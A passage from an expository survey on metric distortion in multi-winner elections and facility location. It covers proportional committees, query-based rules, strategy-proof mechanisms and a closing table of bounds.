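In both arrangements, each voter is at the same point as her favourite candidate. The committee must leave out one candidate. If it leaves out c or d, the first arrangement may be the true one, and that candidate's supporter is then 1 unit from her nearest member, whereas a committee of c, d and one of the others would have had zero cost. If it leaves out a or b, the same happens in the second arrangement, so the ratio is infinite either way. A lottery must leave out some candidate with positive probability, so in one of the arrangements its expected cost is positive while the best cost is zero. Copying each voter extends the example to large electorates. The example also applies to a group that elects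 some of its own members, because every voter is at a candidate's position.

With a single winner, the four voters couldn't all have a cost of zero, because the distance between the two camps would add to every candidate's total. Mistaking one small gap for another would matter little by comparison. This is why rankings are always enough to choose a nearly optimal single winner, a result that Anshelevich and colleagues call counter-intuitive in their survey. With three winners, every voter in the example can have a cost of zero, so even a small mistake is infinitely worse than the optimum.

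For larger q, the construction replaces each candidate with a block of q candidates at the same point, so a voter is satisfied only if her whole block is elected. The best committee contains two full blocks for the separated pair and q more members for the other camp. This takes 3q seats, so the construction works only if q is at most k/3.

When q is between k/3 and k/2, three blocks of voters can still force high distortion. Take two seats, nearest-member cost and 201 voters, of whom 100 rank x, y, z, another 100 rank y, x, z, and one ranks z, y, x. If z does not get a seat, the lone voter may be at z, with x, y and all the other voters together at a distant point, and the ratio of the committee's cost to the optimal cost is infinite. If z gets a seat, x or y does not. The candidates may then be at 0, 1 and 2, with each voter at their favourite, so the committee costs 100, while electing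 x and y would have cost 1.

The rule *Polar Opposites* keeps the loss proportional to n. To fill two seats, it picks any voter i, finds the voter j whose favourite i ranks lowest among all the voters' favourites, and elects the favourites of i and j.

- Suppose i and j have the same nearest member in the best committee. Then j's favourite is at most c(i) + 2c(j) from i, and so is every other voter's favourite. Going through her own favourite and then i, any voter v is at most c(v) + 2c(i) + 2c(j) from i's favourite.
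- Otherwise, each member of the best committee is nearest to either i or j. Any voter v shares a nearest member with one of them, and she is at most c(v) + 2c(i) or c(v) + 2c(j) from that voter's favourite.

In both cases v's distance is at most c(v) + 2C, so the total is at most (2n + 1)C. Caragiannis and colleagues prove a bound of 4n + 1 for every q in this range.

Suppose a voter's cost for a committee of k members is the distance to the voter's q-th nearest member. When q is more than k/2, any two voters share at least one of their q nearest members. The costs therefore obey the triangle inequality, so we can treat each committee as a single candidate. A voter's ranking of candidates shows which of two committees has the nearer q-th member, so voters don't need to rank committees. Every single-winner distortion guarantee then applies to committees, including 3 for deterministic rules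 and 2.1248 for lotteries.

The number of possible committees is a practical obstacle. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten candidates out of 20. Caragiannis and colleagues gave a fast rule with distortion 9, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later reduced the distortion to 3 with Plurality Veto. Plurality Veto gives points only to committees that are some voter's first choice, so it considers no more committees than there are voters.

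### Comparing a committee with the best single candidate

*Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (Banihashem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) still counts each voter's distance to the nearest committee member, but divides the total by that of the best single candidate, which is an easier standard than the best committee of the same size. On a line, two members are enough for a ratio of 1, because the best single candidate is always the nearest one to the left or right of the median voter, and a rule can elect both.

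In other spaces, two candidates may not include the best one. Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, extends the lemma behind the bounds for plurality and Condorcet winners to committees. Suppose a share s of voters prefer some member of committee W to an outside candidate c, and take social cost as an average. Each of these voters is at least as close to W as to c, so the distance from c to its nearest member of W is at most twice her distance to c. Averaging over these voters, c is at most 2·SC(c)/s from W. The other voters lose at most this distance if W replaces c. So

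$$SC(W)\;\le\;SC(c)+(1-s)\,\frac{2\,SC(c)}{s}\;=\;\Big(\frac2s-1\Big)SC(c)$$

If we elect everyone except the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, s is at least 1 − 1/m, and the ratio is at most 1 + 2/(m − 1). Banihashem and colleagues had already proved that this is the best possible ratio for committees of m − 1 members, even in a plane. The ratio is 2 with three candidates and about 1.22 with ten.

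Much smaller committees also achieve distortion below 3. Song, Nguyen and Lin proved that every election with at least five candidates has a committee of five such that, for any candidate outside it, at least 53.5% of voters prefer some member to that candidate. Peters's bound then limits distortion to 2.74, which settles a question that Banihashem and colleagues left open. For a committee of 100, the bound is 1.22, however many candidates there are.

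Two members are also enough to get below 3. Seddighin and Seddighin's lottery over two candidates has distortion slightly below 3, and if both candidates are elected, each voter's distance to the nearer one is at most her expected distance under the lottery. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 7/3 with two members, because the elections used to prove this bound for two-candidate lotteries also work for pairs.

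Extra members help less if the aim is to minimise the largest distance from any voter to the committee. On a line, the best ratio is 2 with two members, 1.5 with three and 1 with four. In a plane, the best ratio stays at 3 even if the committee includes all but one candidate. The omitted candidate may be 1 unit from every voter, while the one voter who ranks it first is 3 units from every other candidate.

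### Asking for a few distances

To compete with the best committee of the same size, a rule can have voters report some exact distances. In the election with four voters, the rankings don't show whether the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. Voter 1's distance to b and voter 3's distance to d show which gap is larger in both arrangements.

*On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* gives a rule for electing k candidates on a line using voters' rankings and a few distance queries. It elects the leftmost and rightmost candidates, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from all the members so far. Because the rankings narrow the search, finding the farthest candidate between two neighbouring members takes at most three queries. With n voters, the rule has distortion of at most 5n and needs at most 6(k − 3) + 3 queries, or 45 for ten seats.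 No deterministic rule has bounded distortion with k − 3 queries or fewer, which is 7 for ten seats.

Constant distortion on a line takes on the order of k log n queries. The method repeatedly splits the stretch of the line that adds most to the estimated total cost. This produces a short list of representative candidates, from which the rule chooses the committee.

*Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (Pulyassary and Swamy, 2025) gives randomised rules that achieve constant distortion in any metric space, mainly for groups that elect their own members. Under one rule, each voter answers a number of questions of order log k · log n. Her ranking already orders the candidates by distance, so a binary search can find how many are within a given distance, which takes about ten questions with 1,000 candidates. The rule uses these searches to sort distances into bands,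 then runs a standard clustering algorithm on the rounded values. Another rule needs only about k²(log n)² answers in total, ignoring smaller factors, so most voters in a large electorate answer no questions.

Minimising the largest distance takes fewer queries, and the number doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. Burkhardt and colleagues elect anyone first, then repeatedly elect the person farthest from the current committee. Suppose the person farthest from the final committee is r away. That person and the k members are then k + 1 people who are all at least r apart. Two of them share a nearest member in the best committee, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more from that member. The ratio is therefore at most 2. The rule queries k(k − 1)/2 distances, or 45 for ten seats, and a version that queries only 2k reaches a ratio of 4.

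*Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (Gadekar, Gionis and colleagues, 2025) adds quotas that guarantee seats to demographic groups. It achieves a ratio of 3 using 2k² queries and a ratio of 5 using on the order of k(log k)² queries.

### Proportional committees

None of these costs rewards proportional representation directly. Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2023), in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*, propose a definition that does. One seat corresponds to a quota of n/k voters, rounded up, so a group with t quotas of voters has a claim to t members. For every such group, compare two totals:

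- the distances from each voter in the group to the t members nearest to her
- the distances from the whole group to the t candidates who would suit it best.

A committee is *γ-proportionally representative* if the first total is never more than γ times the second. With one seat, the only group large enough is the whole electorate, so γ is the ordinary distortion of the winner. In the example with 60 voters at 0 and 40 at 10, the quota is 20. The committee with one member at 0 fails for every γ, because the 60 voters are entitled to three members and could have had all three at distance zero.

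Aziz and Lee's *Expanding Approvals Rule* needs only rankings. In round τ, each voter who doesn't yet have a representative approves her top τ candidates. As soon as a full quota of these voters approves a candidate, that candidate gets a seat and those voters drop out. The rule fills any seats left at the end arbitrarily. If all voters at the same point rank the candidates in the same order, the first candidate at each point wins a seat in round 1, the second in round 2, and a third at 0 in round 3, so the committee has three members at 0 and two at the other point.

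Its summed distance is 2,400, compared with 2,000 for the committee that gives the majority everything. *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space* (2025) shows that, when distances are known, one can find committees that are within a constant factor of the lowest sum and also meet other standards of fairness to groups, such as Aziz and colleagues' Proportional Representative Fairness.

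No rule can guarantee a constant γ for every group, even with all distances known. Kalayci and colleagues therefore protect only groups that are α times as large as the quota requires, for some α above 1. The Expanding Approvals Rule then achieves

$$\gamma\;\approx\;1+6.71\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

For α = 2, the bound is about 14.4. It grows without limit as α approaches 1, and Kalayci and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable.

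A weaker condition, *proportional fairness*, has a constant bound without this allowance. It requires that, for every group of voters at least as large as the quota and every candidate c, some voter in the group has a committee member at most γ times as far from her as c is. Kalayci and colleagues proved that the Expanding Approvals Rule achieves γ = 5.71 and that no deterministic rule using only rankings can achieve a γ below 2 + √5 (about 4.24). *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (2025) closed the gap by showing that the rule achieves 2 + √5.

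To prove this, take a group of voters the size of one quota and a candidate c without a seat. Let r be the worst rank that anyone in the group gives c, and let j be a voter who ranks c there. By round r, everyone in the group would approve c, so the rule must already have given some voter i in the group a representative w from i's top r candidates.

1. Voter j has r candidates no farther from her than c. All of them are within d(i, c) + 2d(j, c) of voter i, so i's top r candidates, including w, are also within that distance.
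2. Going through c and i, voter j is at most 3d(j, c) + 2d(i, c) from w.
3. Let x = d(j, c)/d(i, c). Then w is at most 1 + 2x times as far from i as c is, and at most 3 + 2/x times as far from j. The first number rises with x and the second falls. They are equal when x is the golden ratio, where both are 2 + √5, so at least one of them is never above 2 + √5.

Rankings alone give no guarantee for nearest-member cost, but they are enough for this one because it covers only groups of at least one quota. In the election with four voters and three seats, the quota is 2, so the single voter whose favourite is not elected is not covered on her own. If the rule knows all the distances, the best known value of γ is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

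## Strategy-proof rules for choosing several winners

When only the distance to a voter's nearest committee member counts, no rule that uses rankings alone can bound the distortion for committees of three or more, but a bound is possible if candidates' positions are public. *Favorite-Candidate Voting for Eliminating the Least Popular Candidate in Metric Spaces* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2019) applies the idea behind Anshelevich and Zhu's single-winner rule to committees. The rule treats each voter as if they were at their favourite candidate's position, then elects the committee with the smallest total distance from those positions. If voters are honest, the distortion is at most 3 for any number of seats, and no deterministic rule that receives only favourites can do better.

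Voters may gain by lying under this rule. Suppose two seats are open, the candidates are at −99, 0, 1 and 2, ten voters are at 1, ten are at 2, and one is at −49.4. If the last voter names her favourite, the candidate at 0, the rule elects the candidates at 1 and 2, since this leaves a stand-in distance of only 1. Her nearest winner is then 50.4 away. If she names −99 instead, the rule elects that candidate to avoid a stand-in distance of 100, and her nearest winner is 49.6 away. Her lie raises the voters' total true distance from 50.4 to 59.6.

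### Electing everyone but one

With m − 1 seats for m candidates, only one candidate is eliminated, and the same rule is strategy-proof. Chen and colleagues mention companies that dismiss their lowest-rated employee each year and talent shows that drop one contestant per round. Each candidate's score is the number of votes it receives times its distance from the nearest other candidate. This score equals the total stand-in distance if that candidate is eliminated, so the rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest score. A voter can only want a different result if the rule eliminates her favourite. Voting for someone else lowers her favourite's score and raises the other candidate's, so her favourite is still eliminated.

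A lottery can do better than 3. It eliminates one candidate, choosing each with probability proportional to 1/sᵐ, where s is the candidate's score. If candidates at 0, 2 and 5 have 3, 4 and 1 votes, their scores are 6, 8 and 3, and their elimination probabilities are about 11%, 4% and 85%. Eliminating a candidate without votes makes no voter worse off.

Let o be the candidate that the best committee leaves out. Eliminating y instead adds at most s(y) to the total distance, and the best total is at least s(o)/2, so the distortion is at most

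$$1+\frac{2}{s(o)}\sum_{y\ne o}P(y)\,s(y)\;\le\;3-\frac2m$$

where P(y) is the probability of eliminating y. The bound is highest when all scores are equal. The lottery is strategy-proof because a vote for a candidate always makes its elimination less likely.

Chen and colleagues proved that these limits of 3 and 3 − 2/m hold even if voters submit full rankings. In their closing section they conclude that "accessing the very limited information is often enough", but they don't discuss exact locations. A similar short argument shows that the limits also hold if voters report their exact locations. A voter doesn't care who is eliminated as long as her favourite stays, so she wants her favourite's chance of elimination to be as small as possible, however strong her preference. Under a strategy-proof rule, that chance therefore can't depend on her location, as long as her favourite remains the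 same.

Suppose the m candidates are at the ends of a star with arms of length 1, with one voter at each end. Some candidate is eliminated with probability at most 1/m. If its supporter moves almost to the centre, that probability doesn't change. The voters' total distance to their nearest winners would then be about 1 if that candidate were eliminated and about 3 if any other were. The expected ratio is therefore at least 3 − 2/m. Under a deterministic rule, some candidate has no chance of elimination, so the ratio is 3. Knowing the exact locations can't improve either guarantee.

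### When voters want the loser to be far away

Chen and colleagues also study the case where a voter's benefit is her distance from the eliminated candidate, which could be, for example, the site a town picks for a waste depot. The ratio is now the largest possible total benefit divided by the actual total benefit. Eliminating the candidate with the largest total distance from the stand-in positions gives a ratio of at most 3, the best for deterministic rules.

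This rule isn't strategy-proof. Suppose the candidates are at 0, 4 and 10 and a single voter is at 6.5. If she names her nearest candidate, at 4, the rule eliminates the candidate at 10, who is 3.5 from her. If she names the candidate at 10 instead, the rule eliminates the candidate at 0, who is 6.5 from her.

One strategy-proof lottery draws a voter and eliminates a random candidate she didn't name. Its ratio is at most 1.523 with two candidates, and at most 3 − 4/(m + 2) with m candidates that are all equally far apart. On a line, the best candidate to eliminate is always the leftmost or the rightmost, so tossing a coin between these two guarantees a ratio of 2 without any ballots. Chen and colleagues lower this to 13/7 by slightly favouring one end according to the votes, but voters can manipulate that rule.

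Deterministic rules for this problem do benefit from fuller ballots. The comparison below is derived here rather than taken from a published result. With three candidates at 0, 1 and 2, a rule that uses rankings can eliminate whichever end candidate more voters rank last. Each voter wants the farther end candidate eliminated, so this is a majority vote between two options in which no voter gains by lying, and its ratio is 3.

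Suppose voters name only their favourite candidate. A voter just left of 1 and a voter just right of 1 both name the middle candidate, but they want the candidates at opposite ends to lose. If changing one vote could switch the loser from one end to the other, one of these voters would gain by lying.

If every voter names the middle candidate, the rule must eliminate one of the end candidates, say the one at 0, because all the voters may be at 1. Now suppose the voters switch to naming 0, one at a time. The rule can't switch to eliminating the candidate at 2, and it can't still eliminate the candidate at 0 once everyone names 0, because all the voters may be there. So at some point it starts eliminating the middle candidate. Let q be the share of voters who name 0 at that point.

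- Just before the change, the voters who name 0 may be there and the rest near 1/2. Eliminating 2 would then give 3 + 4q/(1 − q) times as much benefit.
- Just after it, the voters who name 0 may be near 1/2 and the rest at 1. Eliminating 2 would give 1 + 2/q times as much.

In a large electorate, the larger of these is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. A rule achieves this bound if it eliminates the middle candidate when at least 41.4% of voters name 0, and eliminates 0 otherwise.

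### Two winners from favourites alone

Chen and colleagues knew of no strategy-proof rule with a distortion guarantee for other committee sizes, even for two seats. Ren and Wang (2022), in *Two-Winner Election Using Favorite-Candidate Voting Rule*, give several such rules for two seats when each voter's cost is the distance to the nearest winner. With three candidates, electing two leaves out only one, and Ren and Wang show that the lottery's distortion of 7/3 is then the best possible, even when voters and candidates all lie on a line.

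With four or more candidates, the loss depends on σ, the largest distance between two candidates divided by the smallest. Suppose the candidates are again at −99, 0, 1 and 2, with ten voters at 1, ten at 2, and the last voter at −49.5, midway between −99 and 0. She can honestly name either of those two candidates as her favorite, so a strategy-proof rule must elect the pair at 1 and 2 with the same probability p whichever she names.

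- If she names −99, she may be standing there. Electing the pair at 1 and 2 then costs 100, while the best pair costs 10.
- If she names 0, she may be standing there. The pair at 1 and 2 then costs 1, and every other pair costs at least 10.

A deterministic rule has a ratio of at least 10 in one of the two cases. A lottery has ratios of at least 1 + 9p and 10 − 9p, so one of them is at least 5.5. For four candidates on a line, Ren and Wang's general lower bound is min(n, √σ)/3 for deterministic rules and min(n, √σ)/12 for lotteries.

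The *Two-Extremes* rule elects the leftmost and rightmost candidates that receive votes. A voter between the extremes can only push them farther away by changing her vote, and a voter beyond them gets her favourite by naming it. The distortion is 2n − 3, reached when the candidates are at −2, 0 and 2, one voter is at −1 and votes for −2, one is at 2, and the other n − 2 are at 0. The rule then elects the candidates at −2 and 2, which leaves the voters at 0 a distance of 2 from the nearest winner.

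Lotteries are more restricted in three or more dimensions. Ren and Wang construct an arrangement of candidates in which, if the rule treats voters equally, a committee's chance of election depends only on how many votes its own members receive. This is because a voter can be equally close to two favourites while her distances to the other candidates vary. For her to be indifferent between voting for one favourite and voting for the other at all these distances, switching her vote between them must not change the chance of any committee that contains neither.

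Because of this, a distant candidate can raise the distortion. Suppose three candidates are close together and each gets a third of the votes. Some pair of them wins with probability at least 1/3. If the supporters of the remaining candidate all switch to a distant candidate, the pair still wins with probability at least 1/3, which leaves a third of the voters far from both winners. The distortion is therefore at least σ/6.

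Their lottery *Pair-Independent* has distortion below 1 + 6σ. It is equivalent to drawing a voter at random, electing her favourite, and then doing the same among voters with a different favourite. On average, at most three times as many voters miss out on their favourite as under the best pair. Each of them loses at most the largest distance between candidates, while each voter whose favourite the best pair leaves out adds at least half the smallest distance between candidates to that pair's total distance from voters. Together, these facts give the bound.

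*Sequential Dictator* does the same with a fixed order of voters. It is deterministic, and its distortion is 2(n − 2)σ + 1. No deterministic rule that treats voters equally has finite distortion here. To see why, suppose four voters name four different candidates and the rule elects a and b. Now suppose instead that b has two votes and two of a, c and d have one each. The rule must elect b and one of those two, because no other pair qualifies. Whether b wins with a particular partner can't depend on who else has votes. So any two of a, c and d must include exactly one candidate who wins with b, which is impossible.

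### Would locations help with two seats?

Ren and Wang end by asking whether mechanisms that use location information are "strictly more potent than mechanisms using single-candidate voting rule". Their lower bound on a line doesn't settle this, because the voter at −49.5 ranks −99 above 1 and a voter at 0 ranks 1 above −99, so a rule that receives rankings could treat them differently.

Some limits on strategy-proof rules hold for every type of ballot, even when voters report their exact locations. If one voter stands at a very distant candidate, a rule with low distortion must elect that candidate almost surely, which leaves one seat for the other n − 1 voters. The results for one winner in a plane then give lower bounds of 2n − 3 for deterministic rules and 3 − 2/(n − 1) for lotteries. On a line, placing the voters at −2, 0 and 2, with a candidate at each point, gives a lower bound of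 7/3 by the argument from the star. The lower bounds for lotteries are small constants, but the distortion of the known rules grows with σ or n, so it is unclear whether any strategy-proof lottery has constant distortion with exact locations.

Constant distortion is possible if the two facilities can go anywhere. *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2010) introduces the *Proportional Mechanism*, which places one facility at a randomly drawn voter's location. It then draws another voter with probability proportional to her distance from that facility, and places the other facility at her location. The mechanism has distortion 4 in any metric space.

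To see why lying doesn't pay, fix the first facility. Let d be a voter's true distance from it, d′ the distance from her false location, e the distance between her true and false locations, and c her expected cost if she is honest. If d′ is at most d, the lie only makes the rule less likely to choose her. If d′ is greater, the change in her expected cost has the same sign as

$$d'\min(d,e)-(d'-d)\,c$$

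This can't be negative. Her cost c is at most d, because she can always use the first facility, and d′ − d is at most e by the triangle inequality.

The Proportional Mechanism also works with fixed candidates if every voter stands at a candidate's position, as when a group elects two of its own members. Voters then only need to name a candidate. Voters who stand between candidates are harder to handle because the rule cannot put a facility exactly where they are.

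Deterministic strategy-proof rules do badly even when any point can win. Lu and colleagues prove that on a line, such rules have a ratio of at least (n − 1)/2. They show that voters who share a location can't gain by lying together, and then consider two large groups very close to each other and one voter far away. A rule with a lower ratio would have to give each group its own facility and leave the distant voter far from both, although the groups could share one facility with almost no extra distance.

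This bound also holds for fixed candidates. If strategy-proof rules had a lower ratio on ever finer and longer grids of candidates, the limit of those rules would achieve that lower ratio on the whole line, contradicting the bound. Deterministic strategy-proof rules that use location ballots therefore can't improve on the distortion of Two-Extremes on a line by more than a factor of about 4.

### Two different facilities

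A resident who needs both a school and a clinic cares about the distance to each. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris study how to place two facilities at different sites from a fixed list. Each voter's approvals are public, and her cost is her total distance to the facilities she approves. Their results for general metric spaces are nearly complete.

The best distortion a deterministic strategy-proof rule can achieve is 2n − 1, the same as for one winner. One rule achieves this by selecting voters in a fixed way and letting their preferences determine the sites. If some voters approve both facilities, the rule selects one of them and uses the two sites nearest to her. Otherwise, it selects one supporter of each facility, and they pick the sites for their facilities one after the other.

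As with one winner, the lower bounds depend on enlarging the space until every ranking of the sites occurs. Suppose the sites are at 0, 2 and 5 on a line, where nobody ranks the middle one last. Add a point at distance 7 from the site at 0, 7.5 from the site at 2 and 6.5 from the site at 5, so that a voter there ranks the middle site last. A detour through the new point is at least 13 long, so no existing distance changes, and the triangle inequality holds because the new distances differ by less than the gaps between sites. The same construction works for every other ranking. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three sites are possible and the other voters' reports are fixed, a facility's site depends on a single dictator among the voters who approve only that facility.

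For universally truthful lotteries, the best distortion lies between 4 − 4/n and 4 when n is even. Random dictatorship for one facility approaches 3, and the extra 1 arises because two facilities can't share a site. Suppose half the voters approve only the school and half only the clinic. Everyone in one half is at site s. In the other half, everyone is at another site except one voter, who is midway between the two sites and barely prefers s. If she is the dictator for her facility, she may take s. This leaves her own group far from its facility and forces the other group's facility away from s. Since only one facility can be at s, this can happen in only one of the two halves. Averaged over which voter is in the middle, it adds 1 to the distortion.

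When no voter supports both facilities, a lottery achieves a distortion of 4. It chooses which facility to place first with probability proportional to the square of its number of supporters. A random supporter of that facility picks its site, and then a random supporter of the other facility picks from the remaining sites. These rules use only each voter's top two sites, and the lower bounds hold even if voters report their exact locations.

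The best deterministic ratio for minimising the largest individual cost is 5. Suppose the best possible value is 1 and one dictator takes the site that is best for the other facility. The two best sites are then at most 2 apart, so the other dictator can find a site within 3 of her. That site is at most 4 from the taken site, and so at most 5 from any of her facility's supporters.

Letting the two dictators pick in random order lowers this to 4, because the collision causes a loss in only one of the orders. No universally truthful rule can go below 3.75, and Kanellopoulos and Voudouris reach 3.8 with a rule that uses exact distances. If the dictator who picks first is almost as close to her second-nearest site as to her nearest, the rule sometimes limits the other facility to that second site or to sites far away. She has no reason to lie about her distances, because she doesn't care where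 the other facility goes.

On a line, the best deterministic distortion is 7, and the best for universally truthful lotteries is between 2.5 and 3. When the objective is the largest individual cost, the best distortion is 3 for both kinds of rule. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris conjecture that a more elaborate lottery reaches 2.5. GPT-6 Astra produced a candidate proof, but they found it too long and complex to check reliably by hand.

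### When the budget covers one facility

A city may be able to afford only one of k facilities, such as a hospital for children, for trauma or for old people. *Truthful Facility Location with Candidate Locations and Limited Resources* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2025) models this choice with voters and possible sites at points between 0 and 1. A voter's benefit is 1 minus her distance from the facility that is built if she approves of it, and zero otherwise.

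No deterministic strategy-proof rule has a bounded ratio. Suppose the only site is at 1, and two voters near 0 approve different facilities. The rule picks one facility, and the voter who approves the other gets nothing. If that voter moves to 1, the rule still can't pick her facility, because otherwise she could have gained by claiming to be at 1 when she was near 0. The total benefit is then almost zero, while picking her facility would have given 1.

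When approvals are public, the best ratio a lottery can achieve is k. To prove the lower bound, suppose k voters near 0 each approve a different facility. At least one facility has a chance of at most 1/k, and that chance can't rise when its supporter moves to 1. The lottery that achieves k never uses the reported positions, so asking for them doesn't improve the ratio.

The 2025 paper also claims a ratio of k when approvals are private, but some voters can then gain by lying. For example, with three facilities that have 5, 4 and 3 supporters, and sites at 0.9 and 1, the lottery gives the most popular facility a chance of 31.7% and each of the others 34.1%. If one supporter of the most popular facility approves only the runner-up instead, the runner-up becomes the most popular, and her own facility's chance rises to 34.1%. Giving all facilities equal chances in such cases removes the incentive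 to lie, but the ratio can then reach k²/(k − 1), which is 4.5 for three facilities.

If positions are public and only approvals are private, a deterministic rule achieves 2.325 for any k, and 2 for two facilities. The two-facility rule picks the site with the smallest total distance from all voters and builds whichever facility gives more benefit there. No deterministic rule can get below 1.5, and no lottery can get below 1.2.

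### Where the ballot matters

The table gives bounds for strategy-proof rules, using nearest-member cost unless otherwise noted. "Any" means the bounds are the same for all ballots that include at least a favourite.

| Setting | Ballot | Lower bound | Upper bound | Do exact locations help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but one, deterministic | Any | 3 | 3 | No |
| All but one, lottery | Any | 3 − 2/m | 3 − 2/m | No |
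| Loser far away, candidates at 0, 1 and 2, deterministic | Favourite | 5.83 | 5.83 | Yes, but rankings are enough |
| | Ranking or location | 3 | 3 | |
| Two seats, line, deterministic | Any | (n − 1)/2 | 2n − 3 | By a constant factor at most |
| Two seats, line, lottery | Favourite | min(n, √σ)/12 | min(2n − 3, 1 + 6σ) | Open |
| | Location | 7/3 | min(2n − 3, 1 + 6σ) | |
| Two seats, three or more dimensions, deterministic | Favourite | max(2n − 3, σ/6) | 2(n − 2)σ + 1 | Open |
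| | Location | 2n − 3 | 2(n − 2)σ + 1 | |
| Two seats, three or more dimensions, lottery | Favourite | σ/6 | 1 + 6σ | Open |
| | Location | 3 − 2/(n − 1) | 1 + 6σ | |
| Two different facilities, any space, deterministic | Top two or more | 2n − 1 | 2n − 1 | No |
| Two different facilities, any space, universally truthful | Top two or more | 4 − 4/n (even n) | 4 | Not in large electorates |
| The same, largest individual cost | Top two | 3.75 | 4 | Open |
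| | Location | 3.75 | 3.8 | |
| One of k facilities, public approvals, lottery | None needed | k | k | No |
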